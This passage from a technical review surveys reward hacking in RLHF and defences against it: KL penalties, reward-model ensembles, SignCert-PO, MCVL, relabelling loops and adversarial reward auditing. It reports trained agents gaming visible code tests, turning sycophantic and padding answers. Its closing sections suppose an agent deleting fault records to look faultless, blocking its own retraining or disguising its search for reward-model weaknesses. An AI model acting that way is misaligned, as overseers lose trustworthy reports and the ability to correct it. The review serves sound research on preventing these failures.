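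Random dropping works less well when several criteria state nearly the same requirement. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time. Block Dropout raised the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain again came from the medical agent whose results varied so much between runs.

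### Evidence after optimisation

Agents could train on Adv-RM for two to three times as long, but it raised accuracy on RewardBench only from 83.3% to 84.0%. A developer who compared only the benchmark scores would have seen little reason to use it. A developer could also overrate a repair that improves accuracy on fixed comparisons but leaves other errors for an agent to find.

The evidence for several newer repairs is mainly of the weaker kind, measurements on fixed answers. *HARVE* (2026) changes a reward model's final layer so that it ignores internal directions associated with known exploits. It needs only a small set of matched pairs and no retraining, and it improved eight reward models on a benchmark of 1,203 pairs. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports scores that barely change with answer length, also measured on fixed answers.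 *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) resets individual neurons that respond to irrelevant features. Training with DPO on the corrected reward model's labels produced more truthful agents, but DPO does not search for high scores as PPO does.

| Choice | Evidence from agents optimised against the grader |
|---|---|
| Information bottleneck (InfoRM) | Less decline late in training; little advantage on harmlessness over an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty |
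| Removing a named bias (DIR) | Better benchmark results for length; only fixed comparisons for agreement and formatting |
| Adding exploits found by an attacker (Adv-RM) | Two to three times as many useful training steps |
| Adding answers to other prompts (RRM) | A strong result, but less stable training than with Adv-RM |
| Dropping rubric criteria at random | Less decline after the peak, clearest on science |
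| Adding empty openings to a judge's training data | None; tested on fixed responses |
| Editing the final layer (*HARVE*) | None; tested on fixed comparisons |

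## Limiting how hard the agent optimises

Even a carefully built reward model has some errors, so developers also limit how hard the agent optimises for a high score. They usually use a KL penalty, which reduces the agent's reward as its policy moves away from the reference policy.

### What the KL penalty allows

Under the KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score and β is the penalty's weight, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit once in 1,000 outputs, and the reward model scores it 5 points above every other output. The optimal policy then raises the exploit's probability, relative to other outputs, by a factor of exp(5/β).

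| β | Growth factor | Exploit's share of outputs | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1% | 0.02 |
| 1 | 148 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.4 |

In this example, halving β twice takes the exploit from rare to almost all of the agent's output. The exploit's score lead affects the result only through its ratio to β, so an exploit with a lead of 10 points would still make up 13% of the output at β = 2. Copying β from another project therefore doesn't guarantee protection, because the two reward models may use different scales and make errors of different sizes.

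*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows how to predict the effect of a given β without training. The developer draws outputs from the reference policy, scores each with the proxy and with a gold measure, and weights each output by exp(proxy score / β). The weighted average of the gold scores estimates the gold reward that the optimal policy would earn. The developer can reuse the same sample for every value of β.

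In their experiments, such estimates usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt, but took more when β was small. However, they tested the method only with the same reward model for training and evaluation. A sample of 1,000 outputs also has a 37% chance of containing no example of the exploit above, and the estimate would then not reveal it.

Real training also falls short of the formula. On a summarisation task and a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n earned nearly the highest proxy reward possible at each KL divergence, while PPO, GRPO and DPO earned much less. A developer can use the formula to find a plausible range for β, but needs a pilot run to choose a value within it.

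It is also doubtful whether the penalty does more than slow training down. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping and that, at a given KL divergence, it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so they left it out of their other experiments. PPO already limits the size of each update, and this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why. They warn that the finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

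### Errors with heavy tails

A KL limit gives no protection against some kinds of error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite average, some policies can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, the extreme scores come from error, and these policies end up no better than the reference policy.

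Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time but very rarely produces an output with an enormous score. Suppose it produces outputs scoring above t with probability 10/t, which raises the average proxy reward by at least 10 points. The table compares its KL divergence from the reference policy when the reference policy produces such outputs with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and with probability exp(−t) (a light tail).

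| t | Share of outputs above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

As t grows, the same gain in proxy reward requires almost zero nats with the heavy tail, but it always requires about 10 nats with the light tail.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result. If the error and the true quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit. (The proof also assumes that the proxy reward varies continuously.)

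The evidence suggests that current reward models are light-tailed. In tests of two open reward models on random text and 16,000 outputs from a language model, most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. In a search for texts with extreme scores, the best one scored only about 2 points above the average. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

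Light tails alone don't prevent overoptimisation, which Gao and colleagues observed in practice. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on the quality of the output. For example, suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go mostly to mediocre outputs whose errors raised their scores, and stricter selection will eventually stop improving true quality.

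A developer can rule out heavy tails by capping the score. In the first example, capping the exploit's lead at 2 points would cut its share at β = 0.5 from 96% to 5%. But the agent would have no reason to prefer one output over another when both score above the cap. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would learn from a capped score to ignore the rare large gains and losses that matter most.

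### Budgets for steps and samples

Stopping training early and keeping n small in best-of-n sampling both limit optimisation. A developer who knows how often the reference policy produces an exploit can calculate the largest acceptable n. If an exploit occurs once in 1,000 outputs, the chance of drawing it at least once is about 1% for n = 10, 10% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000. If the reward model always prefers the exploit and the developer can tolerate it in 1% of answers, n should be at most 10.

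Reinforcement learning has no equally simple rule, because training changes how often the agent produces the exploit. The developer has to find the peak with a pilot run, as in the test protocol, and stop the real run somewhat before it. Stopping early usually sacrifices little of the gain. On the earlier example of a fitted curve, which peaks at 20 nats, stopping at 10 nats gives up about 5% of the gain, and continuing to 40 nats loses about 8%. Training past the peak can lose much more if the agent suddenly discovers an exploit, which a smooth curve doesn't capture.

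A KL divergence limit chosen in the pilot carries over to the real run only if both use the same optimiser and settings. Either way, the developer should check some outputs against the gold measure during the real run, since the agent may find an exploit that did not appear in the pilot.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a practical case

A budget can differ between tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with two kinds of reward. For mathematics, programming and logic, the reward came from rules. A program compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the agent's code on test cases. The team avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen agents exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

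Rule-based rewards allowed very long training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

No rule can check whether an answer to a general question is helpful, so the team trained a reward model to score helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. The team kept only pairs with a clear preference and made sure the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. It trained a second reward model to detect unsafe answers.

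The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the team used these preference rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that training on them for longer could lead the agent to exploit them. In one run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the agent's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, declined.

The KL penalty probably contributed little to this caution. The coefficient was only 0.001 for R1-Zero and for the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, and the team replaced the reference policy with the current agent every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how far the agent moved within each 400-step block, but not in total.

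The last stage raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, from 62.1% to 87.6%, and the score on a similar test, Arena-Hard, from 75.6% to 92.3%. AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The gains on general instructions may partly reflect how the tests are graded, because language models grade both, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled the training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format. The 400 steps suited one agent and one pair of reward models, so other developers would have to find their own number by testing.

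### Ensembles and pessimism

Instead of stopping, a developer can lower the reward wherever it looks unreliable. Disagreement among reward models trained for the same task is one sign of unreliability. The agent can then optimise the lowest of their scores, or the mean score minus a multiple of the variance. In the table, five reward models score three answers.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
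|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Nonsense that one model overrates | 6.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −1.04 |
| Padded answer that all five overrate | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

The mean ranks the nonsense above the sound answer because one very high score outweighs four low ones. Both pessimistic rules reverse that order. But all three rules rank the padded answer first, because the reward models all give it a high score.

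The reward models also need a common zero point for their scores to be comparable, and ordinary training doesn't set one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the scores for each pair of responses towards zero.

Early results were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) repeated the synthetic experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. When the labels were noisy, best-of-n selection using an ensemble achieved about 75% more gold reward than selection using a single reward model did on average. Both pessimistic rules prevented overoptimisation up to n =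 12,500, but the plain mean did not.

With PPO, pessimism reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented the rest without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a penalty of 0.2, and the agent then performed much worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after testing ensembles on real human preferences. They found three cases in which the reward models in an ensemble shared an error. Training against an ensemble that rewarded helpfulness raised the share of answers in list form from about 8% to about 50%, although lists were equally common among the preferred and rejected answers in the ensemble's training data. When the task was summarising Reddit posts, training against an ensemble doubled the length of the summaries and the amount of text copied from the post. When the ensemble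 rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and lost most of their numbers.

The difference between the two studies probably comes from the labels. Human choices can contain a consistent bias for the reward models to learn, whereas labels reversed at random do not. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to show uncertainty about borderline cases but show too little about inputs far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

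More varied reward models helped somewhat. Best-of-n summaries beat the reference policy's 90% of the time when each reward model started from a separately pretrained language model, 87.3% when the reward models shared a pretrained model, and 85.3% with a single reward model. But pretraining several large language models is very expensive. Later researchers found cheaper ways to build ensembles, such as training small add-on components for one shared model, but these don't make the underlying models more varied.

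Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since explained both results theoretically. When an ensemble averages its models' scores, adding models brings the agent's performance closer to what it would be with the average of every reward model the same training process could produce. The remaining difference shrinks with the square root of the number of models, so four times as many models halve it. Adding models therefore brings training closer to the ideal if that average is accurate, but it doesn't stop the agent from learning to write lists if the average favours them.

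### Discounting fragile judgements

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding unreliable scores with only one reward model. It builds on GRPO, which reinforces answers that score above their group's average and suppresses those that score below it. The difference between an answer's score and the average is called the advantage, and the worst errors give the advantage the wrong sign.

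The method, SignCert-PO, measures how easily each sign could flip. A reward model's final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of internal features. The smallest change to those weights that would flip the sign of answer j is

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖,

where Aⱼ is the advantage, hⱼ is the answer's list of features and h̄ is the group's average. SignCert-PO then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where ε is a threshold.

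Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 2, but the features of one are 4 units from the average and those of the other are 20 units away. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1, so with ε = 0.2 their multipliers are 0.6 and −1. Training reinforces the more typical answer at 60% of the usual strength but suppresses the unusual one. This reversal can affect many answers. In one experiment, the researchers set ε so that Δ was below it for 40% of the answers in each batch.

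Several methods were compared by how often the trained agent's answers beat human-written ones, according to a stronger scorer. The ensemble in the table used the mean of its reward models' scores minus a penalty for their variance.

| Task and agent | Reference policy | Ordinary training | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
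| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings. In the sixth, a method that also changes how the reward model is trained did best, reaching 78.3%. On the instruction tasks, ordinary training made both agents worse than the reference policy, but SignCert-PO did not. It added almost no time to each training step.

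The ensemble did worse than ordinary training on all four summarisation settings. The test was demanding because the researchers used three smaller reward models to keep the total size the same, but larger reward models did not help the ensemble with Pythia 1B. Four of the six ensemble results come from single runs.

Ono and colleagues also compared SignCert-PO with early stopping. When they trained Pythia 1B on summaries in the ordinary way, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then declined. Stopping at that peak would have given a lower gold reward than SignCert-PO had at the end of training. But SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed under both ordinary training and SignCert-PO when the penalty was only 0.001.

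The researchers chose each method's settings by its win rate under the gold scorer, so a developer needs some trusted judgements to get similar results. The method also can't detect errors that the reward model makes by a wide margin, because a large advantage with ordinary features looks robust.

### Screening experience before learning from it

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, screen out harmful experience before the agent learns from it. Their method, MCVL, works with agents that store their experience and learn from it repeatedly. When a new step brings a reward that differs clearly from what the agent's own reward predictor expected, MCVL does the following:

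1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new step in its data and one without.
2. It simulates both copies and estimates their long-term reward with the original agent's current reward predictor and value function.
3. It keeps the new step only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other.

In one test environment, the agent first learns in a safe version that pushing a box upwards earns points. The full version also has a faulty cell that gives 5 points whenever the agent steps on it, and the quickest way to collect these points repeatedly involves pushing the box down. A copy of the agent that learns from the faulty reward starts pushing the box down. The original agent's predictor still gives higher scores to pushing it up, so the copy scores lower and MCVL discards that learning step.

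Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four simple grid environments and three simulations of moving robots, with ten runs in each. Ordinary agents exploited the faulty rewards in all seven, while MCVL agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the robot simulations, MCVL agents did much better than agents that stopped learning after the initial training, so the screening still allowed useful learning.

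If the estimates are never wrong by more than ε, MCVL never accepts a step that would lower the forecast policy's true return by more than 2ε compared with leaving the step out, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, so small losses could add up over many decisions.

MCVL depends on early experience without exploits, from which the agent learns what normal rewards look like. For the robots, random movements were enough, but the grid environments needed special versions with the loophole removed. In one grid environment, an object makes every tomato look watered to the agent, and the method worked only when the simulation tracked the real state of the tomatoes. The faulty rewards were also built into the environments by hand. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a language model trained on human preferences, whose early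 experience may already include answers that the reward model overrates.

### What each limit costs in useful learning

The KL penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose the reference policy writes excellent answers 10% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores them one point above the rest. With no exploit available, the optimal policy would write them 45% of the time at β = 0.5, but only 15% of the time at β = 2, the setting that held the exploit to 1%.

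Small values of n have the same drawback. Best-of-10 will rarely find an exploit that occurs once in 1,000 outputs, but it is just as unlikely to find a brilliant answer that rare. Early stopping ends progress on every task at once, including those where the reward model is still accurate. DeepSeek avoided much of this loss because it had reliable rules for scoring reasoning tasks and could train with them for much longer than with learned preferences.

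Pessimism does the most harm with unusual answers. If five reward models score an excellent but unconventional answer at 3.0, 3.0, 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5, its minimum is 0.5, which is below the sound answer's 0.8 in the earlier table. The variance rule gives it 1.45 and still ranks it higher. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that optimising the minimum can reduce performance for this reason. An ensemble also requires keeping several reward models in memory, or using smaller ones that may each be less accurate.

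SignCert-PO can suppress a good answer whose advantage is fragile. Its benefit shrank as Ono and colleagues gave the reward model more preference data, but it did no harm when the reward model was already reliable. MCVL's main drawback is the computation it needs, since every check requires training two copies of the agent and simulating both. This is practical in a small grid environment, but would take a very large amount of computation for a large language model.

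## Correcting the reward model while the agent trains

Limiting optimisation leaves the reward model's errors in place. Developers can also correct those errors as the agent finds them, by repeating four steps:

1. Sample outputs from the current agent.
2. Ask people, or a trusted model, to compare them.
3. Retrain the reward model with the new comparisons.
4. Continue training the agent on the new scores.

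In the earlier example, the reward model overrated length. Labellers who compared the agent's summaries at 50 or 60 words would have preferred the shorter ones, and the retrained reward model would have stopped rewarding length.

### Early evidence from Atari games

Christiano and colleagues ran these steps at the same time. While the agent played and learned from the predicted reward, a program sent pairs of clips to a rater, and the reward model kept training on the rater's choices. To test whether fresh labels mattered, they trained some Atari agents with 5,000 comparisons collected only at the start of training, instead of 5,500 spread over the run. In this test, a program with access to the game's score made the comparisons.

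Some of the Pong agents trained on early labels learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player mostly loses points, so the reward model probably learned little about winning them from the early clips.

Ibarz and colleagues collected 500 comparisons before training and up to 6,300 during it. While new labels were arriving, the game score sometimes dropped as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy. These drops were temporary, and the agents recovered. Exploitation lasted only when a new agent trained on a frozen reward model.

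### How often to relabel, and which outputs

An exploit usually has to spread a little before labels can correct it. Suppose it starts at one output in 1,000, and training doubles its odds every 20 steps. It would make up 3% of outputs after 100 steps and half of them after 200. A batch of 100 labelled outputs would have a 10% chance of containing the exploit at the start and a 96% chance at step 100. A developer who waits until step 200 will almost certainly see it, but by then the agent's behaviour will have changed a lot.

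Christiano and colleagues collected labels fastest at the start of training, when the reward model had learned least. In the Atari games, the labelling rate fell to half its initial level after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. This saves labels, but an exploit that appears late gets fewer corrections. Labels were already a large part of the cost in 2017. For one Atari run, the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25.

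They also tried to choose informative pairs. Three reward models predicted the winner of each candidate pair, and the rater saw the 10% of pairs on which their predictions varied most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from this method and chose their clips at random. Reward models can also share an error, which disagreement between them won't reveal, so it also makes sense to use some labels on outputs that score very highly.

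### Old comparisons and the agent's starting point

The loop can also run in separate rounds, each with a new batch of labels, a new reward model and a full training run. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter agent over four such rounds, usually with eight random seeds. In each round, the latest agent answered 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model compared its answers in place of human labellers. A new 70-million-parameter reward model then guided 6,000 steps of PPO with almost no KL penalty.

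In the first round, the gold reward collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, agents that restarted from the reference policy each round kept a positive gold reward even at high divergences.

Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Reward models trained on only the newest batch, or on a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds, did less well but still far better than the first round's reward model. Since these two options used no more data than the first round, their improvement probably came from training on comparisons of newer agents' outputs. The further gain from using all the comparisons probably came from the larger amount of data. In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues had instead trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new behaviour would carry enough weight.

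The most reliable way to train the agent was to return it to the reference policy at the start of every round. Agents that carried on from the previous round had already overoptimised, and a better reward model did not fix this. Their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Their outputs had also lost much of their variety, so the new reward model had few different outputs to score. As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues started some agents part of the way back towards their previous starting point. These agents improved steadily but did not catch up with those returned to the reference policy, and the most badly overoptimised ones did not recover.

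The Atari agents recovered from their dips without being restarted. Their reward model changed continually, so it could probably correct an exploit before the agent had abandoned its other behaviour. A developer who keeps training the same agent should therefore relabel often. If the rounds are long, it is safer to restart the agent, or at least return to a checkpoint from before the decline.

### What repetition can remove

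In 2022, Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(a − b·log d), to predict the effect of repeated rounds. They assumed that the agent covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, that the distances add up, and that a and b stay the same for every new reward model. Each round then contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and k of them give

R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

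The last term, b·d·log k, is the gain from using k rounds instead of one. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold reward in a single round peaks at 1.8, when d = 4.5. Covering the same distance in two rounds would give 3.0, in three rounds 3.8 and in four rounds 4.3, so each extra round adds less than the one before. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

Repetition helps with the errors on unfamiliar outputs reflected in b, because new labels can correct them. It doesn't help with the noise reflected in a, because each new reward model has random noise of its own. The paper's first author, writing online as leogao, states the prediction in terms of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Repetition should reduce "extremal" Goodhart, which occurs far from the training data, but not "regressional" Goodhart,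 which comes from noise.

The results of Wolf and colleagues match part of this. The gains shrank after three rounds, and the collapse far from the reference policy largely disappeared. But their experiment is not a clean test of the formula, because their best agents restarted each round, so the distances did not accumulate. Keeping all the comparisons also gave later reward models more data, which can reduce ordinary errors too. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every design.

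Both studies treated a gold model's judgements as the truth, so they don't account for consistent errors in the labels, which would recur in every new batch. leogao considers it plausible that most of the difficulty comes from this gap between the labels and what people want.

### Corrections within a single run

On tasks with known answers, a program can supply fresh labels at every step. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics in *Cooper*. With a fixed reward model, the agent's accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% at around step 120, while its rewards approached the maximum of 1.

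Hong and colleagues had a rule-based checker that compares final answers. In a test, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct answers because it could not read many formats. They therefore used it to pick good examples, then had a language model rewrite each one to end in a wrong answer. The reward model learned to score the original above the rewrite, and could still credit correct answers that the checker would have missed. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained on the checker alone or on a fixed reward model. *CoRe* (2026) applies a similar principle to video generation by continually refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples.

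Open-ended tasks have no such checker. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model as it is and subtracts penalties from its score. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the agent's answers. It looks for bad habits in the answers that scored above their group's average, since training reinforces those answers, and can add one penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every answer against the list, and each penalty that applies lowers the score by half a point. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it.

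The table gives benchmark scores over 200 training steps.

| Task | Reward model alone: best | Reward model alone: final | With penalties: best | With penalties: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical counselling | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 | 54.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the counselling agent ended up starting about 60% of its replies with "Okay", and almost all of the creative-writing agent's stories contained the word "galactic". A single reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, and a reward model that scores replies one at a time can't detect the repetition. The counselling scores may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because GLM 5.2, the language model that wrote the penalties, also graded that benchmark.

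Baldo and colleagues then used the exploits to retrain the counselling reward model. They paired high-scoring answers that triggered no penalty with answers that triggered at least one, and added about 15,000 such pairs to the original 30,000. The reward model's test accuracy hardly changed (78.5% before and 78.6% after), and a new agent exploited it again, mostly in new ways. They retrained the reward model only once and kept it fixed for the new agent's full run. The result shows that one round of correction is not always enough, but it is little evidence about a reward model that keeps learning.

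Wang and colleagues warn that an agent and a reward model that keep adapting to each other can also settle into exploitation that is harder to notice. They consider human preference data from outside the loop necessary, because training only on rewards that a model generates itself often fails to produce a reliable judge.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Labels on the agent's own outputs come only after an exploit has appeared. Before the main training starts, Beigi and colleagues' Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) looks for exploits by training two networks against each other while the reward model stays frozen.

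One network, the hacker, starts as a copy of the reference policy. A second network, the auditor, takes the reward model's internal representation of an answer, just before the final layer turns it into a score, and estimates the probability that the answer is genuinely good. The hacker is rewarded with the reward model's score, but loses reward when the auditor's estimate is low.

The auditor's examples of good answers are the preferred answers from the original comparisons. To find exploits, Beigi and colleagues compare the internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt. They treat a hacker's answer as an exploit if it outscores the preferred answer but differs from the rejected answer in a different direction than the preferred answer does. For example, if the preferred answer is mainly more accurate, a hacker's answer that scores even higher for its tone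 alone counts as an exploit. After a warm-up, the auditor trains only while the hacker is fooling it. A store of up to 1,000 hard cases keeps it from forgetting earlier exploits.

The main agent then trains on the reward model's score multiplied by A^γ, where A is the auditor's probability and γ sets how severe the reduction is. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its score and an answer with A = 0.2 keeps 4%. The scores must be positive, because multiplying a negative score by a number between 0 and 1 would raise it.

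The table gives the results for agents based on Llama-3.1-8B. The second-to-last column gives the results when the researchers retrained the reward model once on the hacker's answers and used no auditor.

| Measure | Reference policy | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | Adv-RM | Retrained reward model | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
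| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Summary length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 261 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Match with reference summaries (ROUGE-L) | 22.8 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 25.0 |
| Programs that game visible tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Programs that pass hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 37.3% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

ARA removed most of the added sycophancy and length and kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness. The correction was less complete on code, where almost a fifth of the programs still gamed the tests. The pattern was the same for two other language models.

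Beigi and colleagues say ARA beats the retrained reward model because retraining is a one-time fix, while the auditor acts throughout training. But the auditor isn't updated during that training either, and in a longer run the agent might find answers that fool it too. The auditor's advantage more likely comes from information that the reward model's score leaves out. On 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all high-scoring, the reward model averaged 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits, while the auditor averaged 0.89 and 0.21. In another evaluation the auditor was less reliable, ranking a genuine answer above an exploit about 82% of the time.

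The defence carries over to some kinds of exploit but not all. Training with an auditor trained only on sycophancy cut average response length from 347 to 178 tokens, but reduced gaming of code tests only from 61% to 48%. An auditor trained on code reduced it to 20%. Exploitation also carried over, since a hacker trained only to game code tests had a sycophancy rate of 59%, against 36% for the reference policy. ARA is also hard to combine with continual relabelling, because retraining the reward model changes the internal representations the auditor was trained on.

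### Exploits that an agent finds by planning

These methods all require some agent to have already produced the exploit. But an agent that can plan, like the actor in Turner's argument, may work out an exploit without trying it. This could happen even if the raters made no mistakes and the reward model was trained alongside the agent, because the reward model can still be wrong about outcomes unlike any the raters have judged.

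In an extreme case, the agent might obtain the reward model's parameters and calculate which situations would score highest. Researchers do something similar with image classifiers when they adjust an image until the classifier assigns the highest possible probability to "dog". The result is usually a strange pattern that looks little like a dog. The situations that score highest under a reward model might be just as unlike what its designers intended, and an agent that brought them about could do great harm.

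Relabelling helps only if the first instance does little harm. A pointless rally in Pong is harmless, but an agent that manages a company's servers might delete every record of past faults because it predicts that this will make the system look faultless. Raters can mark this down afterwards, but that won't restore the records. The agent might also foresee that its developers would retrain the reward model once they saw the result. If the current reward model gives a low score to a future that includes this retraining, an agent that aims for a high score has a reason to prevent it.

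None of the experiments described here test this objection, because their agents learned from outputs they had actually produced. Better reward models might also generalise well enough that the outcomes they rate highest are good, even if they aren't the best possible. This would be hard to achieve, because it has to hold for every outcome the agent can reach, not only those close to the training data. The objection is therefore strongest for capable planners whose mistakes are irreversible, and much weaker for a language model that writes summaries in a test environment.

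Developers could penalise any outcome that a detector flags as unfamiliar. Recognising that an outcome is new is easier than judging how good it is, so the detector has an easier task than the reward model. But the agent then has an incentive to fool the detector. The penalty also applies to the many new outcomes that are good, and it might lead the agent to try to stop the world from changing.

Another remedy is to learn a range of plausible reward functions and optimise the lowest of their estimates, as with the pessimistic ensembles described earlier. To the extent that the reward functions disagree about unfamiliar outcomes, this also makes the agent avoid those outcomes, whether they are good or bad.

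A strong prior over actions would restrict the agent to plans that resemble sensible behaviour. The KL penalty is a mild version of such a prior. But some high-scoring harmful plans may still look ordinary enough to pass. A developer could allow only a short list of approved actions, but such an agent would be of little use and would struggle to compete with less restricted ones.

Developers might also penalise the agent for searching for weaknesses in the reward model, by judging how the agent plans as well as what it achieves. This search is hard to tell apart from ordinary planning, which also looks for actions that score highly. The penalty would also give the agent a reason to disguise its search.

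### Feedback on hypothetical outcomes

Leike and colleagues propose teaching the reward model about dangers that the agent has never encountered by having people judge some outcomes before they happen, rather than making the agent avoid everything unfamiliar. Users could describe pitfalls they foresee, or a model of the environment could generate scenarios for them to rate. An agent that plans already predicts the results of its actions, so it could show the user a prediction and ask for a judgement before acting. The server agent would then learn, before deleting the records, that doing so is unacceptable.

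However, the predictions have to be good enough for a person to judge. A model of the environment is least reliable about situations the agent has never visited. Leike and colleagues warn that a generated video of such a situation might omit important details or make no sense to a person. They suggest written descriptions may work better, much as people learn about dangers from stories.

A description can also be accurate but misleading. "The number of recorded faults will fall to zero" is true whether the agent repairs the faults or deletes the records. An agent seeking a high score would benefit from such vague wording, so it is safer to have a separate system, which gets no reward for approval, write the description.

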